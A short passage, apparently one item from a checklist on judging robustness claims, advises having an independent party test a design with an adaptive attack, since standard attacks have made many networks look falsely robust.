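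7. **Has someone with no stake in the design tested it with a method built for it?** Standard attacks made many networks look robust until somebody adapted the attack.
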